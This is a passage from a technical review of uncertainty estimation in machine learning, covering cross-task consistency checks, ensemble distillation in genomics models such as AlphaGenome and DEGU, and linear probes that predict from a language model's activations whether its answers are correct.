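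The model generates its predictions from random noise, so an operator can also run it five times and measure the spread of the predictions. On familiar simulations, the spread predicted the size of the error slightly better than the mismatch did. The mismatch was the better indicator on the Orszag–Tang vortex, a standard flow that was not in the training data. Five steps ahead, the vortex had a smaller spread than all 50 familiar simulations but a larger round-trip mismatch than any of them. Repeated sampling clearly failed here, but the evidence comes from a single unfamiliar flow.

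The check is less reliable on long runs. Scheinker measured the gap between the share of actual errors that fell within the predicted ranges and the intended share. This gap was 0.013 across all predictions but reached 0.27 at some depths of 40 steps or more. The ranking of simulations remained good, so an operator could still find the worst long runs but should not rely on the predicted size of their errors. Adding the average mismatch over the whole run reduced the gap from 0.23 to 0.09 at 40 steps, but only from 0.27 to 0.22 at 80. Detection of the vortex also weakened partway through the run, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.88.

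Scheinker's theory gives one reason for expecting trouble. If $E_i$ is the actual squared error after $i$ steps, then

$$\sqrt{E_i}\le\sqrt2\,\mu^{-i}\left(\sqrt{C_i}+\delta_i\right).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the error of a backward run that starts from the true final states. Each backward step multiplies the difference between two runs by at least $\mu$. If $\mu$ is 0.95, the factor in front of the bracket is 2.4 after 10 steps, 11 after 40 and 86 after 80. On a long run, the error can therefore be large even when the mismatch is small, because the backward steps may have shrunk the difference between the runs.

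The benefit also varied between systems. On a simulation of hot and cold gas mixing, the correlation between the mismatch and the error at a fixed number of steps was only 0.11, and the number of steps alone predicted the error better. On a standard fluid benchmark, the mismatch was no better calibrated than the number of steps. A network trained to output its own variance was better calibrated than either, and an ensemble of ten such networks was the best calibrated.

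### What training for consistency does to the warning

Much of the work since 2020 has used relations between tasks to train models. Nakano, Chen and Demachi (2021), in *Cross-Task Consistency Learning Framework for Multi-Task Learning*, feed each task's prediction into a network that predicts the other task, and penalise mismatches. *Learning Multiple Dense Prediction Tasks from Partially Annotated Data* (2021) compares tasks in a learned common space, and reports better results than Zamir and colleagues' method on indoor scenes when all tasks have equal weight in training. *Consistency Learning via Decoding Path Augmentation for Transformers in Human Object Interaction Detection* (2022) needs no pretrained conversion networks because it chooses intermediate answers that are parts of the final one.

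Training of this kind can improve accuracy, but it can also remove the conflict that would have served as a warning. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are two predictions of the same quantity $y$, such as the two slopes in the road example, and $m$ is their average. If we add a penalty for conflict with weight $\lambda$, the loss is

$$(a-y)^2+(b-y)^2+\lambda(a-b)^2=2(m-y)^2+\left(\tfrac12+\lambda\right)(a-b)^2.$$

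Setting $\lambda$ to 2 makes the penalty on conflict five times as large and leaves the penalty on the error of the average unchanged. A network with limited capacity may then reduce the conflict by letting that error grow. On images without labels, only the conflict term is left, and a model can make it zero by giving the same answer to everything.

Zamir and colleagues' results suggest that conflict can fall more than error does. Consistency training reduced the energy well below that of separately trained networks. The table gives the errors on their indoor test images, multiplied by 100.

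| | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Surface directions | 5.95 | 6.08 |
| Depth converted from predicted surface directions | 8.17 | 4.32 |
| Depth | 2.27 | 2.29 |
| Surface directions converted from predicted depth | 13.62 | 9.46 |

The direct errors hardly changed, while the errors after conversion fell considerably. Zamir and colleagues explain that large, easy areas such as walls dominate the direct errors, and that the converted predictions are more sensitive to fine detail. The improvement is probably real, since the direct depth error fell from 1.99 to 1.63 on a second dataset with more precise 3D data. But an operator who kept an alarm threshold from before consistency training would get fewer warnings even though the direct error was about the same.

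Consistency training can also make a conflict on an unfamiliar image stand out more, because the routes agree closely on familiar ones. Zamir and colleagues think this is why their energy detects unfamiliar scenes. But errors are more likely to be missed on inputs that resemble the training data, where the routes have learned to agree.

The second loss of Zamir and colleagues compares each prediction with the correct answer, both directly and after conversion, so it doesn't reward agreement between two wrong answers. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) uses a similar safeguard for models that answer questions about images. The model gets a bonus for consistency between an image and an altered version of it only if both answers are correct. Without that condition, a model that always chose option A would get the full bonus. Checking the condition requires knowing the correct answers, so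 this safeguard can't be used when training on unlabelled images.

Scheinker points out an extreme case in which a network's backward step is, by design, the exact inverse of its forward step. Suppose a quantity grows by 2 per step, but the model adds 3 going forwards and subtracts 3 going backwards. After ten steps the prediction is off by 10, yet the round trip ends where it started. The mismatch is always zero, so it carries no information. A sensible precaution for other checks is to leave at least one relation out of training and use it only for checking.

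### When a conflict is informative

A check between tasks is reliable only if the relation it assumes holds in real scenes. *TriangleNet* (2022) describes methods that make the borders in a depth map match the borders between labels. But a poster on a wall has a border between labels and no jump in depth, so a conflict there would be a false alarm. Developers can measure this problem by applying the check to the correct answers. If surface directions computed from true depth maps differ from the true surface directions by 4 degrees on average, a 3-degree conflict between predictions is no reason for concern.

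The two answers must also tend to be wrong in different ways. If each answer's error has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 7.1 degrees when the errors are independent and 2.2 degrees when their correlation is 0.9. Zamir and colleagues used separate networks for the routes they found to be sufficiently uncorrelated, so developers of a shared model would have to measure how correlated its heads' errors are.

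Finally, the conflict must track the error in the conditions where the model is used, and there is less evidence that it does. The correlation of 0.67 comes from familiar indoor images. When Zamir and colleagues progressively blurred such images, the energy and the error rose in a similar way. This suggests that the energy can detect a general decline in accuracy, but not necessarily which of two equally blurred images has the larger error. Developers could test this on labelled images from fog or another unfamiliar condition by checking whether those with more conflict also have larger errors.

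## Training a model to output its own uncertainty

Cross-task checks compare a model's answers after training. Developers can also train a model to output an uncertainty with each answer, so a single pass gives both. One way, called distillation, is to train an ensemble and then train a single network to imitate it. The ensemble's members are called the teachers, and the single network the student.

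### What a student keeps of its teachers' spread

Suppose three teachers predict the activity of two DNA sequences.

| | Teachers' predictions | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| Sequence B | 0.5, 2.0, 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |

A student trained only on the teachers' average learns to output 2.0 for both sequences, so a user can't tell that the teachers agreed on A and disagreed on B. A student with a second output trained on the variance can also return 0.01 for A and 2.25 for B.

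Training on the teachers' individual predictions doesn't help if the student has only one output. By the ambiguity identity for squared error, the student's loss is the squared distance between its output and the teachers' average, plus the teachers' ambiguity, which is their spread around that average. The student can reduce only the first term, by outputting the average. The spread keeps the training loss for sequence B from falling below 1.5, but it doesn't affect the output.

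The average and variance also lose some information. If three teachers predict 1.13, 1.13 and 3.73, their predictions have the same average and variance as the predictions for sequence B, even though two of the three teachers agree exactly.

Classifiers lose less information in distillation because averaged probabilities still reflect the total uncertainty. In the earlier example, four ensemble members gave "pedestrian" probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01. A student trained on their average would output 0.5, which shows the user that the prediction is uncertain. It would also output 0.5 if all four members had, so its output can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

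Landgraf and colleagues apply distillation to joint labelling and distance estimation in EMUFormer. They report that its uncertainties are comparable to or better than a deep ensemble's, with about a tenth of the computation.

### AlphaGenome's thousands of outputs

Genomics has some of the largest shared models. Laboratories measure how active each part of the genome is in a particular type of cell, for example by recording how much RNA it produces. The result is a track, with a value for each position in the DNA. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 human tracks or 1,128 mouse tracks. Most of its heads are simple linear functions of a shared representation.

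Researchers mainly want to know what a genetic variant does, so they compare the model's predictions for the sequence with and without the variant. AlphaGenome matched or beat the best available models on 25 of 26 tests of this kind. The exception was a test of splicing, the step in which a cell cuts out parts of an RNA molecule and joins the rest. The specialist model Pangolin scored 0.54 on that test, and AlphaGenome scored 0.51. Training on only one group of related tracks generally gave worse results than training on all of them, so sharing seems to have improved accuracy.

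Avsec and colleagues trained teachers on the whole reference genome, the standard version of an organism's DNA. They then trained one student to reproduce the teachers' predictions on sequences that they had shifted, replaced with the complementary strand or randomly mutated. Without the mutations, the student's score for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene expression fell by 0.06. A student of 64 teachers was about as accurate as the average of four separately trained models, and sometimes more accurate. The student takes less than a second per variant on one GPU.

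Google DeepMind's model card for AlphaGenome presents distillation as removing the need for an ensemble. That is reasonable for accuracy, but the student has no output for how much the teachers' predictions differ. In the *AlphaGenome* preprint, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues explain that the head for a typical track outputs one non-negative number per position. Part of the training loss treats the measurements as Poisson counts. A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, so the implied variance adds no information to the prediction.

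One head provides a kind of confidence. For each letter of DNA, it outputs the probabilities that the letter is one of four types of splice site or none of them. Users have no comparable value for the other outputs, and Avsec and colleagues list estimates of the model's certainty as future work.

The first version of AlphaGenome also reports quantile scores, which could be mistaken for confidence. A high score means that the predicted effect is larger than those predicted for most common variants, but the prediction may still be wrong. AlphaGenome 2, which Google DeepMind's *FAQs* recommend for new analyses, gives only raw scores. According to Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works*, each raw score is a single value per track that summarises the difference between the predictions with and without the variant.

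AlphaGenome 2 also labels each track by whether its training data included measurements for it. Some tracks without measurements have not been benchmarked, and Google DeepMind advises users to treat them as hypotheses. The label is a useful warning about a track, but it is the same for every variant, so users can't tell from it which variants the model is likely to get wrong.

The size of a predicted effect gives a rough measure of confidence. When Avsec and colleagues kept only variants with large predicted effects on gene expression, the predicted direction was right more often. At the cut-off that gave 90% accuracy, they kept 41% of the test variants, compared with 19% for Borzoi, an earlier model, at the same accuracy. A small predicted effect is harder to interpret, because it may be the average of large predictions in opposite directions.

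### Sequences on which replicates disagree

Five replicates of Basenji2, an earlier model that predicts 5,313 tracks, show how often such conflicts occur. Bajwa, Rastogi and colleagues trained them for *Characterizing uncertainty in predictions of genomic sequence-to-activity models*, using the same design and training data but different random seeds.

Bajwa and colleagues tested whether the replicates identified peaks of activity in parts of the reference genome held out of training, and whether they predicted the direction in which known variants change gene expression. The table gives approximate results.

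| Test | All five right | Replicates disagree | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks, all positions | over 80% | under 10% | the rest |
| Peaks at the start of genes | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Direction of a variant's effect | 29% | 55% | 16% |

The high agreement in the first row is partly due to the many positions with no activity, which are easy to classify. Where there was a peak, the replicates disagreed much more often, and many of their unanimous answers were wrong.

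The replicates disagreed most on variants. Their training data contained only one version of each human sequence, so it had no direct examples of how changing a letter affects activity. All five replicates agreed on whether a variant raises or lowers activity for 45% of the variants, compared with about 6% if their predictions had been random. They were right on about 65% of those, compared with 50% by chance, so unanimity among these replicates is only weak evidence that a prediction is right.

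The replicates also disagreed when Bajwa and colleagues used them to predict gene expression from the genomes of 421 people. For each of 3,259 genes, they correlated predicted with measured expression across these people. For 67% of the genes, the correlation was positive for some replicates and negative for others. Averaging the five replicates did not help much.

A further experiment used motifs, which are short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins bind to. The replicates' predictions usually agreed more for inserting a complete motif than for changing one of its letters. This again suggests that the replicates had learned the common patterns better than the effects of small changes.

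Variants on which the replicates disagreed tended to have small average effects. Suppose five replicates predict effects of 0.4, 0.3, 0.05, −0.2 and −0.3 for one variant, and all five predict 0.05 for another. Both averages are 0.05, so a student trained on the average would make the two variants look equally harmless, even though four of the five replicates predict a substantial effect for the first variant, two in each direction.

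AlphaGenome is a newer and more accurate model, so its teachers may disagree less often. But they also learned from reference genomes, so they probably still disagree about some variants, and users can't detect this from the student's output.

### A student that also learns the spread

Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, propose a method called DEGU that keeps this information. They train ten teachers with different random starts, then train a student of the same design to output up to three values for each measurement:

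- the teachers' average prediction
- the standard deviation of the teachers' predictions, as the epistemic uncertainty
- the standard deviation between repeats of the laboratory experiment, as the aleatoric uncertainty

The third output is optional and requires at least three repeats of the experiment. Running the student takes 90% less computation than running all ten teachers.

The students learned epistemic uncertainty well, and their estimates on test sequences correlated strongly with the teachers' actual spread. The variation between experiments was much harder to predict from the DNA. Distillation also improved accuracy. In an experiment on fruit-fly DNA, students trained with a quarter of the data were about as accurate as ordinary networks trained with all of it.

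Zhou and colleagues tested calibration by counting how often the measured activity fell within the student's 95% interval. Intervals based only on the epistemic output were far too narrow. This is expected, because a measurement includes experimental noise and the teachers' spread does not. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the noise and 0.1 for the teachers' predictions, a 95% interval based on the spread would contain only about 30% of the measurements, even if the teachers had no shared error.

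Adding the aleatoric output improved the students' calibration. They were still slightly less well calibrated than networks trained directly to output a variance, but they predicted activity more accurately.

Zhou and colleagues then corrected the intervals with conformal prediction. In a common version of this method, developers divide each error on a held-out set by the model's stated uncertainty and find the value that 95% of these ratios stay below. If that value is 3, every interval extends three times the stated uncertainty on either side of the prediction. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the correction brought every method close to 95% coverage. Because this version scales every stated uncertainty by the same factor, it can leave some intervals too wide and others too narrow. Its coverage guarantee also assumes that new sequences are like the held-out ones, so it may not hold for unfamiliar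 sequences.

#### Results on altered sequences

Zhou and colleagues tested the students on DNA sequences in which they had changed 5% of the letters at random, made larger changes modelled on evolution, or shuffled the whole sequence. Because few laboratories have measured the activity of such sequences, the researchers used the average prediction of ten teachers as the correct answer. The students' predictions were closer to this average than those of ordinary networks. Training the students on altered sequences, with the teachers' predictions as labels, brought their predictions closer still, especially when the training and test sequences had the same kind of alteration.

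This test measures how well a student imitates its teachers. If all ten teachers were wrong about a shuffled sequence, a student that repeated their error would get a perfect score. The test also covers only the predicted activity, so it doesn't show whether the student's uncertainty increases as it should on altered sequences.

A second test used laboratory measurements of single-letter variants in four regulatory regions. The students' predictions generally correlated better with the measured effects than ordinary networks' predictions did. In one region, the predictions with the lowest uncertainty were also the most accurate, but the pattern varied between regions. This is better, though limited, evidence that the uncertainty is useful for variants.

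A variant's predicted effect is the difference between two predictions, so its uncertainty depends on the correlation between them as well as the uncertainty of each. Suppose the teachers' predictions for the usual sequence and for the variant each have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of the effect would be 0.71 if the predictions were independent, but 0.1 if their correlation were 0.98, which is plausible for sequences that differ by one letter. Developers who mainly want to predict effects could train the student on the spread of the teachers' predicted effects.

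### Uncertainty attached to a pretrained representation

DEGU learns a separate uncertainty for each prediction task, so a developer who adds a task needs new teachers. In *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024) propose learning an uncertainty once and reusing it. They attach a small module to a pretrained image encoder to compute one uncertainty value for each image from its representation. Developers can then use the module with new datasets.

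Modules of this kind learn to predict how badly the network does on its original task. If $h(x)$ is the representation of image $x$, $\ell(x)$ is the network's loss on that image and $u$ is the module, a simple training loss is

$$\bigl(u(h(x))-\ell(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Computing $\ell(x)$ requires the correct label, but $\ell(x)$ is only needed during training. Another option is to train the module to rank images by their loss. If one image has a loss of 2.0 and another has a loss of 0.5, training penalizes the module unless its output for the first is sufficiently higher. The module then doesn't have to match the size of the loss, which changes as the network improves.

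Training the module and the encoder together can cause a conflict, because changes that help predict the loss may make the representation worse for the main task. Kirchhof and colleagues resolved this conflict and made training up to 180 times faster, which let them train on ImageNet-21k, a very large collection of labelled photographs. They report that the resulting uncertainties transfer to datasets the module had not seen.

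An earlier benchmark, *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023), tested how well such uncertainties transfer by applying eleven methods trained on ImageNet to eight other datasets. These datasets have different classes, so the network's original class predictions can't be right or wrong there. The benchmark instead checks whether each image's nearest neighbour in the representation belongs to the same class. For example, the nearest neighbour of a sparrow photograph should show the same species. The score is the AUROC for predicting from the uncertainty which images have a nearest neighbour from the wrong class.

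Methods that estimated the uncertainty of the representation, or predicted the loss directly, did better than methods based on the probabilities of the original classes. This makes sense, since confidence that a bird is a "finch" may be a poor guide to whether the representation distinguishes two species of sparrow. But Kirchhof and colleagues concluded that transferring uncertainty remained an open problem. They also found that good uncertainty estimates did not necessarily require worse representations.

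A single uncertainty value per image is convenient, but it isn't specific to a task. A labelling head and a distance head would get the same value even for a blank wall, where one task may be harder than the other. Developers would still have to calibrate the value for each task.

### When the uncertainty fails with the answer

A learned uncertainty is a prediction, so it can be wrong on the same unfamiliar inputs as the answer. This is especially likely when both use the same representation, because feature collapse causes errors in an uncertainty head as it does in any other head. It can also cause errors in a student model that has learned to predict the spread of its teachers' predictions. Separate teachers each have their own encoder, so their predictions may still differ on these inputs.

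Kendall and Gal's depth network learned to output a variance, but this variance did not rise on unfamiliar scenes. It was meant to measure noise in the data, not to detect such scenes, and would mislead anyone who used it for that.

Kirchhof and colleagues found a similar limitation in their pretrained module. Its output captured aleatoric uncertainty separately from epistemic uncertainty. It can therefore help find blurred or ambiguous images, but a low value does not show that an image is familiar.

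Distillation is a partial solution because the teachers can label any input. Developers can give them mutated DNA or images with artificial fog and train the student on the spread of their predictions, without knowing the correct answers. A module that predicts the network's loss can't be trained this way, because calculating the loss requires correct answers. However, developers still have to guess which kinds of unfamiliar input the model will receive. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the extra training helped most when it used the same kinds of input that the model later received.

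Even a student that matched its teachers perfectly would repeat the errors they share. If DEGU's teachers were the five Basenji2 replicates, the student would learn too small an uncertainty for many of the 16% of variants whose direction of effect all five got wrong. The replicates' agreement on direction would not reveal these errors, though a larger spread in their predicted effect sizes might reveal some of them.

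It is also unclear whether a model can learn to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In the ImageNet benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, no method provided a pair of estimates that each measured only one kind. DEGU has a better chance because it trains its epistemic output on the spread of the teachers' predictions and its aleatoric output on the variation between repeated experiments. Zhou and colleagues found that the aleatoric output was similar for different letters at the same position, while the epistemic output varied more. This suggests that the outputs contain different information, but a stronger test would check whether more training data reduces only the epistemic output and noisier experiments increase only the aleatoric one.

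Developers can also keep the teachers and run them when a prediction matters, though running them on every possible variant would be impractical. AlphaGenome Atlas (Google DeepMind, 2026) catalogues the predicted effects of mutations in the human genome, which has about 9 billion possible single-letter changes. At one second per change, a single model would need about 285 years on one GPU to process them all, and ten teachers would need 2,850 years. But ten teachers could process 3,000 candidate variants for a laboratory experiment in just over eight hours.

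## Reading uncertainty from a language model's internal activations

A language model answers trivia questions, solves mathematics problems and writes code using the same network, with no separate head for each task, so all its answers come from one shared representation. If that representation contained a general signal of uncertainty, a program could read it for any task with almost no extra computation. Researchers have found signals that work well on single tasks, but the evidence that one signal works across all tasks is much weaker.

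### How a linear probe works

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of activations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, each list has 3,584 numbers. A linear probe is a small classifier that uses one such list to predict whether the model's answer is right. Building one takes four steps:

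1. Give the model questions with known answers, and save the activations at a chosen layer and token.
2. Label each of the model's answers right or wrong.
3. Fit one weight per activation, so that the weighted sum separates right answers from wrong ones.
4. Test the probe on new questions, first from the same task and then from other tasks.

If $h$ is the list of activations, $\theta$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the probe's output is

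$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta^\top h+b)}}.$$

For example, with activations of 0.5 and −1.2, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.5, the sum is 1.7 and the probability is 0.85. Training minimises

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\log p_i+\lambda\,\|\theta\|^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label ("right" or "wrong") of answer $i$. The last term keeps the weights small. The language model itself doesn't change.

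*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on trivia questions, Winobias (a test of which person a pronoun refers to) and mathematics.

| | Mistral-7B: trivia, Winobias, maths | Llama-3-8B: trivia, Winobias, maths |
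|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75, 0.53, 0.71 | 0.79, 0.61, 0.89 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74, 0.40, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.63, 0.59 |
| Probe at the last token | 0.71, 0.82, 0.74 | 0.81, 0.86, 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer | 0.85, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.83, 0.93, 0.95 |

A probe can predict errors before the model starts answering. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used the activations at the last token of each of 444 programming problems to predict whether the model's code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Problem length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, so some of the apparent self-knowledge in such experiments may come from a simple cue about difficulty.

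### Other things a probe can predict

In early work related to these probes, Kadavath and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). They changed the weights of the whole model, whereas a probe leaves them unchanged. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model's predictions were accurate on familiar kinds of question and still useful on unfamiliar ones, and that the predicted chance of a correct answer rose when the question came with relevant hints.

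Another target is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. A program samples several answers to one question and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

Suppose ten equally likely answers are all worded differently, but seven mean Helsinki, two mean Stockholm and one means Oslo. The semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. Counting each wording separately would give 3.32 bits, even if all ten meant Helsinki.

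Sampling ten answers is slow, so Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single run. The training labels come from the model's own sampled answers, so the method doesn't require known correct answers. But like other checks based on repeated sampling, these probes are likely to miss errors the model makes every time.

High semantic entropy can reflect an ambiguous question rather than an error. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) give the example of asking what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, where "anagram" and "dyslexia" are both acceptable answers. They tested six uncertainty measures, including semantic entropy, and all six predicted errors better on unambiguous questions. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B identified ambiguous questions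 in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with about 0.54 for the uncertainty measures. This advantage disappeared on trivia questions.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a larger model. When a small model was unsure of the next token, they checked whether a large one was confident. If it was, the small model probably lacked knowledge, as it might after "Vänern is the largest lake in". If the large model was also unsure, the text probably had many natural continuations, as "Vänern is" does. They then trained probes on the small model's activations to predict which case applied, without access to the large model.

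For LLaMA models with 7 and 65 billion parameters, the probes had an AUROC above 0.9 on Wikipedia text, and the same probes scored above 0.8 on code. The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, which could have made the task easy, so Ahdritz and colleagues also trained probes on tokens where the small model's entropy was nearly constant. The labels are imperfect because the large model also lacks some knowledge.

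### Transfer from one task to another

The result on code is encouraging, but predicting the next token is the same task in any text. Changing the type of question is a harder test for probes that predict whether an answer is correct. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. When the new task needed a different skill, such as judging the sentiment of a review, the probes did no better than the model's output scores and sometimes did worse. Orgad and colleagues conclude that language models encode several notions of truth.

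In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects and found that they also worked on a subject left out of training. But Levinstein and Herrmann later found that the accuracy of such probes fell by roughly 20% when the statements contained a "not". Probes apparently handle a new subject with the same sentence structure much more easily than a small change in the structure.

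*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test, with three models of up to about 8 billion parameters and seven datasets. Probes trained on any one of three collections of factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) also worked on the other two, but probes trained on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject.

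They explain this by comparing the probes' weights. The cosine similarity of two lists of weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was above 0.7 between the TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes but below 0.5 for most pairs. Pairs with more similar weights also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

"Orthogonal" overstates how different the probes are. With 3,584 activations, two random directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a value of 0.3 or 0.4 suggests that the probes have something in common. A correlation of 0.59 also explains only about a third of the variation in transfer. In a second test, Azizian and colleagues forced each probe to use few activations, and probes for different tasks used mostly different ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such a probe may use only one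 of several activations that carry the same information.

#### Training one probe on several tasks

Training one probe on many tasks did not solve this problem for Azizian and colleagues. When they trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, performance still dropped substantially. They also tried to build a probe for the seventh dataset as a weighted sum of probes for the other six, using labelled answers from the seventh to choose the weights. It did worse than a probe trained on that dataset without this constraint.

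However, a probe trained on all seven datasets was only slightly worse than the seven separate ones, so one set of weights can work for many tasks as long as each task was in the training data. Both results can hold if, for example, a right answer raises a different activation in each task by two standard deviations, and all other variation is independent random noise.

| Probe trained on | AUROC, facts | AUROC, arithmetic | AUROC, a new task |
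|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Arithmetic | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The combined probe adds the first two activations. It loses some accuracy because one of them is noise on any given question. It has also learned nothing about the activation that matters for the new task.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports better results from joint training. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, transferred poorly. Training on three datasets and testing on another raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B by 0.42 on science questions and 0.33 on common-sense questions, and for Qwen2-7B by 0.31 and 0.28. Older GPT-2 models gained at most about 0.05.

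The two findings are compatible. Misconceptions are an unusual starting point that leaves a lot of room for improvement. The reported gains are on science and common-sense questions, whereas Azizian and colleagues included arithmetic and specialised biology. Joint training seems to help when the new task resembles one of the old ones, though nobody has tested both sets of tasks with the same method.

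A transferred probe can also do worse than chance. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and made-up answers, the TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47. At 0.18, a probe rates a wrong answer as more trustworthy than a right one 82% of the time. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99, so the activations did contain a signal. An operator would need labelled answers from the new task to discover that the old probe tended to rank wrong answers above right ones.

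#### Differences between models and directions of transfer

The uncertainty signal seems to transfer between datasets better in some models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on three datasets and compared their accuracy with always guessing the more common label. For a Llama model, the probes beat this baseline by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and 15.2 on the other two. For Gemma and Qwen models, the probes did worse than the baseline on average when tested on the other datasets. However, *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) found poor transfer between multiple-choice datasets for Llama-2-7B, so this result doesn't show that Llama models are generally better.

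Transfer can also work in only one direction, so a single successful transfer is poor evidence of a universal signal. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) trained probes to predict the outcome when a model checks its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, had an AUROC of 0.934 on trivia questions, close to the 0.986 of a probe trained on trivia. A probe trained on trivia had an AUROC of 0.587 on MNLI, compared with 0.868 for a probe trained on MNLI.

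Arithmetic is a recurring problem. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on a model's activations after it had read a question but before it began to answer. On unfamiliar factual questions, the probes predicted whether the model would be correct better than separate classifiers that used only the question's text. But no method could predict success on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and more training examples didn't help. This may be because success on a factual question depends mostly on whether the model has stored the answer, while a calculation can still go wrong at any step.

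*From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compared probes based on activations, attention patterns, output probabilities and other features, and found that the features that worked best on the training task were not the ones that transferred best. Choosing the probe that scores best on its own task may therefore give worse results on other tasks.

### U-Space and the length of the answer

A signal that needs no labelled answers can't overfit to one task's labels. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) built such a signal from the meanings of words. They started with published lists of words that express doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "contradictory", or certainty, such as "unquestionably". They sorted the words into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

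For each word, they calculated which change in a middle layer's activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that word later. In each category, they subtracted the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt words. They then adjusted the four resulting directions slightly to make them perpendicular. Together, these directions form the U-Space.

Their uncertainty score, the U-Lens, uses the activations at the marker that ends the model's written reasoning. Let $a_1,\dots,a_4$ be the components of these activations along the four directions, rescaled so that their squares add up to 1. The score is

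$$S=A\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H_t,\qquad A=\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\log^2\left(1+e^{2a_c}\right)},$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$ of its reasoning. If the activations point equally towards all four kinds of doubt, $A$ is 2.63, and if they point equally away from them, it is 0.63. The second factor is high when the model was often unsure which token to write next.

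Braun and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small on four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and graduate-level questions. The number of tokens in the reasoning and answer alone distinguished wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 68.6%, because models write more when they get a question wrong. To remove this cue, the researchers sorted the answers into ten groups of similar length, measured the AUROC within each group and averaged the results.

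| Score | AUROC | AUROC among answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 68.6% | 52.4% |
| Token uncertainty from five runs, four with altered weights | 69.6% | 60.2% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 56.7% | 55.6% |
| Semantic entropy from ten answers | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Average token entropy | 67.3% | 65.9% |
| U-Lens | 71.1% | 69.2% |

The method with altered weights scored higher than semantic entropy at first, but much of its advantage came from length. In a separate experiment, Braun and colleagues had Gemma 4 count "1, 2, 3" for up to 20,000 tokens before giving the same answer each time. The score from altered weights kept rising, even though the counting was irrelevant to the question. Average token entropy fell towards the low entropy of the counting. $A$ changed only modestly because it depends on a single token.

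Controlling for length shows whether a method adds information beyond length, but in practice an operator has no reason to ignore length, since it is easy to measure. Without the control, length alone had an AUROC of 67.8% on Magistral, compared with 65.7% for the U-Lens. Combining the two might work better than using either alone.

Braun and colleagues also trained several kinds of probe on one benchmark and tested them on the other three. The table compares the U-Lens with two of these probes, again among answers of similar length. The mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations of wrong and right answers.

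| AUROC | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, same benchmark | 77.1% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Linear probe, other benchmarks | 59.1% | 61.6% | 63.5% |
| Mass-mean probe, same benchmark | 70.6% | 66.1% | 64.0% |
| Mass-mean probe, other benchmarks | 67.3% | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| U-Lens | 68.4% | 71.0% | 68.3% |

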